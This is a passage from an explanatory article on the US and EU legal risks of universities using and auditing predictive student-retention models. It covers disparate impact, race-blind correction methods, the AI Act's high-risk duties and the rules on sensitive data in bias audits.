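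The government mainly argues that liability for unequal effects pushes institutions to consider race. An institution that fears a penalty has to look for racial gaps and may then treat people differently by race to close them, which the Constitution restricts. The Department of Education added in its announcement that the old rules allowed demographic data alone to establish a violation. That description leaves out the university's chance to justify its policy, which was part of the process Nixon Peabody describes. Still, a university worried about an investigation might well have found it easier to reduce a gap than to justify the policy behind it.

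The change may not be permanent. The Department of Education issued its rule without inviting public comment, relying on an exemption for matters related to grants and contracts. Education Week (2026) reported that civil rights and education groups called this improper. Nixon Peabody expects challenges in court. The rule also leaves Title VI itself and state law unchanged. Universities in California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, among others, may still have duties concerning unequal effects.

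Deleting a demographic variable can change a university's legal position without changing the model's errors, as in case 1 of the invented examples. The university would no longer use group membership explicitly, so a disparate-treatment claim would lose its most obvious basis. A claim based on unequal effects would be as strong as before, where the law still allows one.

The methods universities use to correct a model carry different legal risks. In the next table, the second column is relevant to disparate treatment and the third to disparate impact.

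| Practice | Can a student's own race change their score or flag? | Unequal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Race as a predictor | Yes | May shrink or grow |
| A separate cut-off for each racial group | Yes | One gap may shrink while another grows |
| Race used in training, with the same value for everyone in prediction | No | May remain |
| Race kept only for audits | No | May remain, but the university can measure them |
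| No data on race | No | May remain, and the university cannot measure them |

Pope and Sydnor proposed the method in the third row. It gives two students who differ only in race the same score, which makes it easier to defend than separate cut-offs. But analysts still use race to set the weights, and it is uncertain how a court would view that.

### May an American university still audit by race?

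The new rules do not prohibit a university from comparing its model's errors by race. The law firm Nixon Peabody points out that federal law still requires universities to keep compliance data and give it to the Department of Education on request, so a university that receives federal money should not assume it can stop collecting data on race. The firm adds that such data can help a university defend itself, because a record of applying neutral criteria consistently is good evidence that it did not intend to discriminate.

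Federal advice on this point is inconsistent. The Attorney General's guidance of July 2025 recommends that institutions rigorously evaluate whether neutral criteria act as proxies for race or sex, which is very hard to do without group data. But its passage on ending diversity quotas recommends looking at academic outcomes "without reference to race, sex, or other protected traits". In December 2025, the Department of Justice criticized the old disparate-impact regulations partly because they led institutions to carry out impact analyses. In *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, the law firm Pillsbury notes the tension between the guidance and the December rule. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, and the December rule removes a reason to conduct audits but does not forbid them.

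Acting on an audit carries more legal risk than conducting one. If a university finds that its model misses many struggling Black students, it could add high-school transcripts to improve the predictions for everyone. It could also choose between two race-blind models because one flags more Black students. Adding transcripts has a clear purpose unrelated to race, but choosing a model for that reason is open to challenge because the guidance warns against using even neutral means to influence demographic representation. The guidance also cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city for discarding promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning applies to choosing a prediction model before anyone receives a score. A university could defend its choice more easily if it chose the model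 that made fewer errors overall and recorded that reason.

### The European Union

European law gives a university less protection for using a model that excludes demographic variables. In the Dutch student-finance case, the government accepted that indirect discrimination had occurred even though the scores did not include migration background.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of educational uses covers admissions, evaluating learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assessing the level of education that someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The list does not name dropout prediction, so the classification of many early-warning systems remains open. A model that predicts course grades and directs students to tutoring could count as evaluating learning outcomes to steer learning. A model that predicts only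 whether students will re-enrol is harder to classify, although using its scores to move students to an easier programme would strengthen the case for treating it as high-risk.

An amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gives universities more time to prepare. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

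Once the duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law does not define sufficient effort. They suggest that policymakers may expect developers to identify and remove strong proxies. In a retention model this could mean removing prior grades, so a university that kept them would need to explain why.

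Such an examination usually requires data on students' groups, and European privacy law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This permission covers audits and does not give universities a general right to use ethnicity as a predictor. Sex, age and family income are not in the sensitive category, so a European university can compare error rates for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but it needs a special legal basis to compare them by ethnicity.
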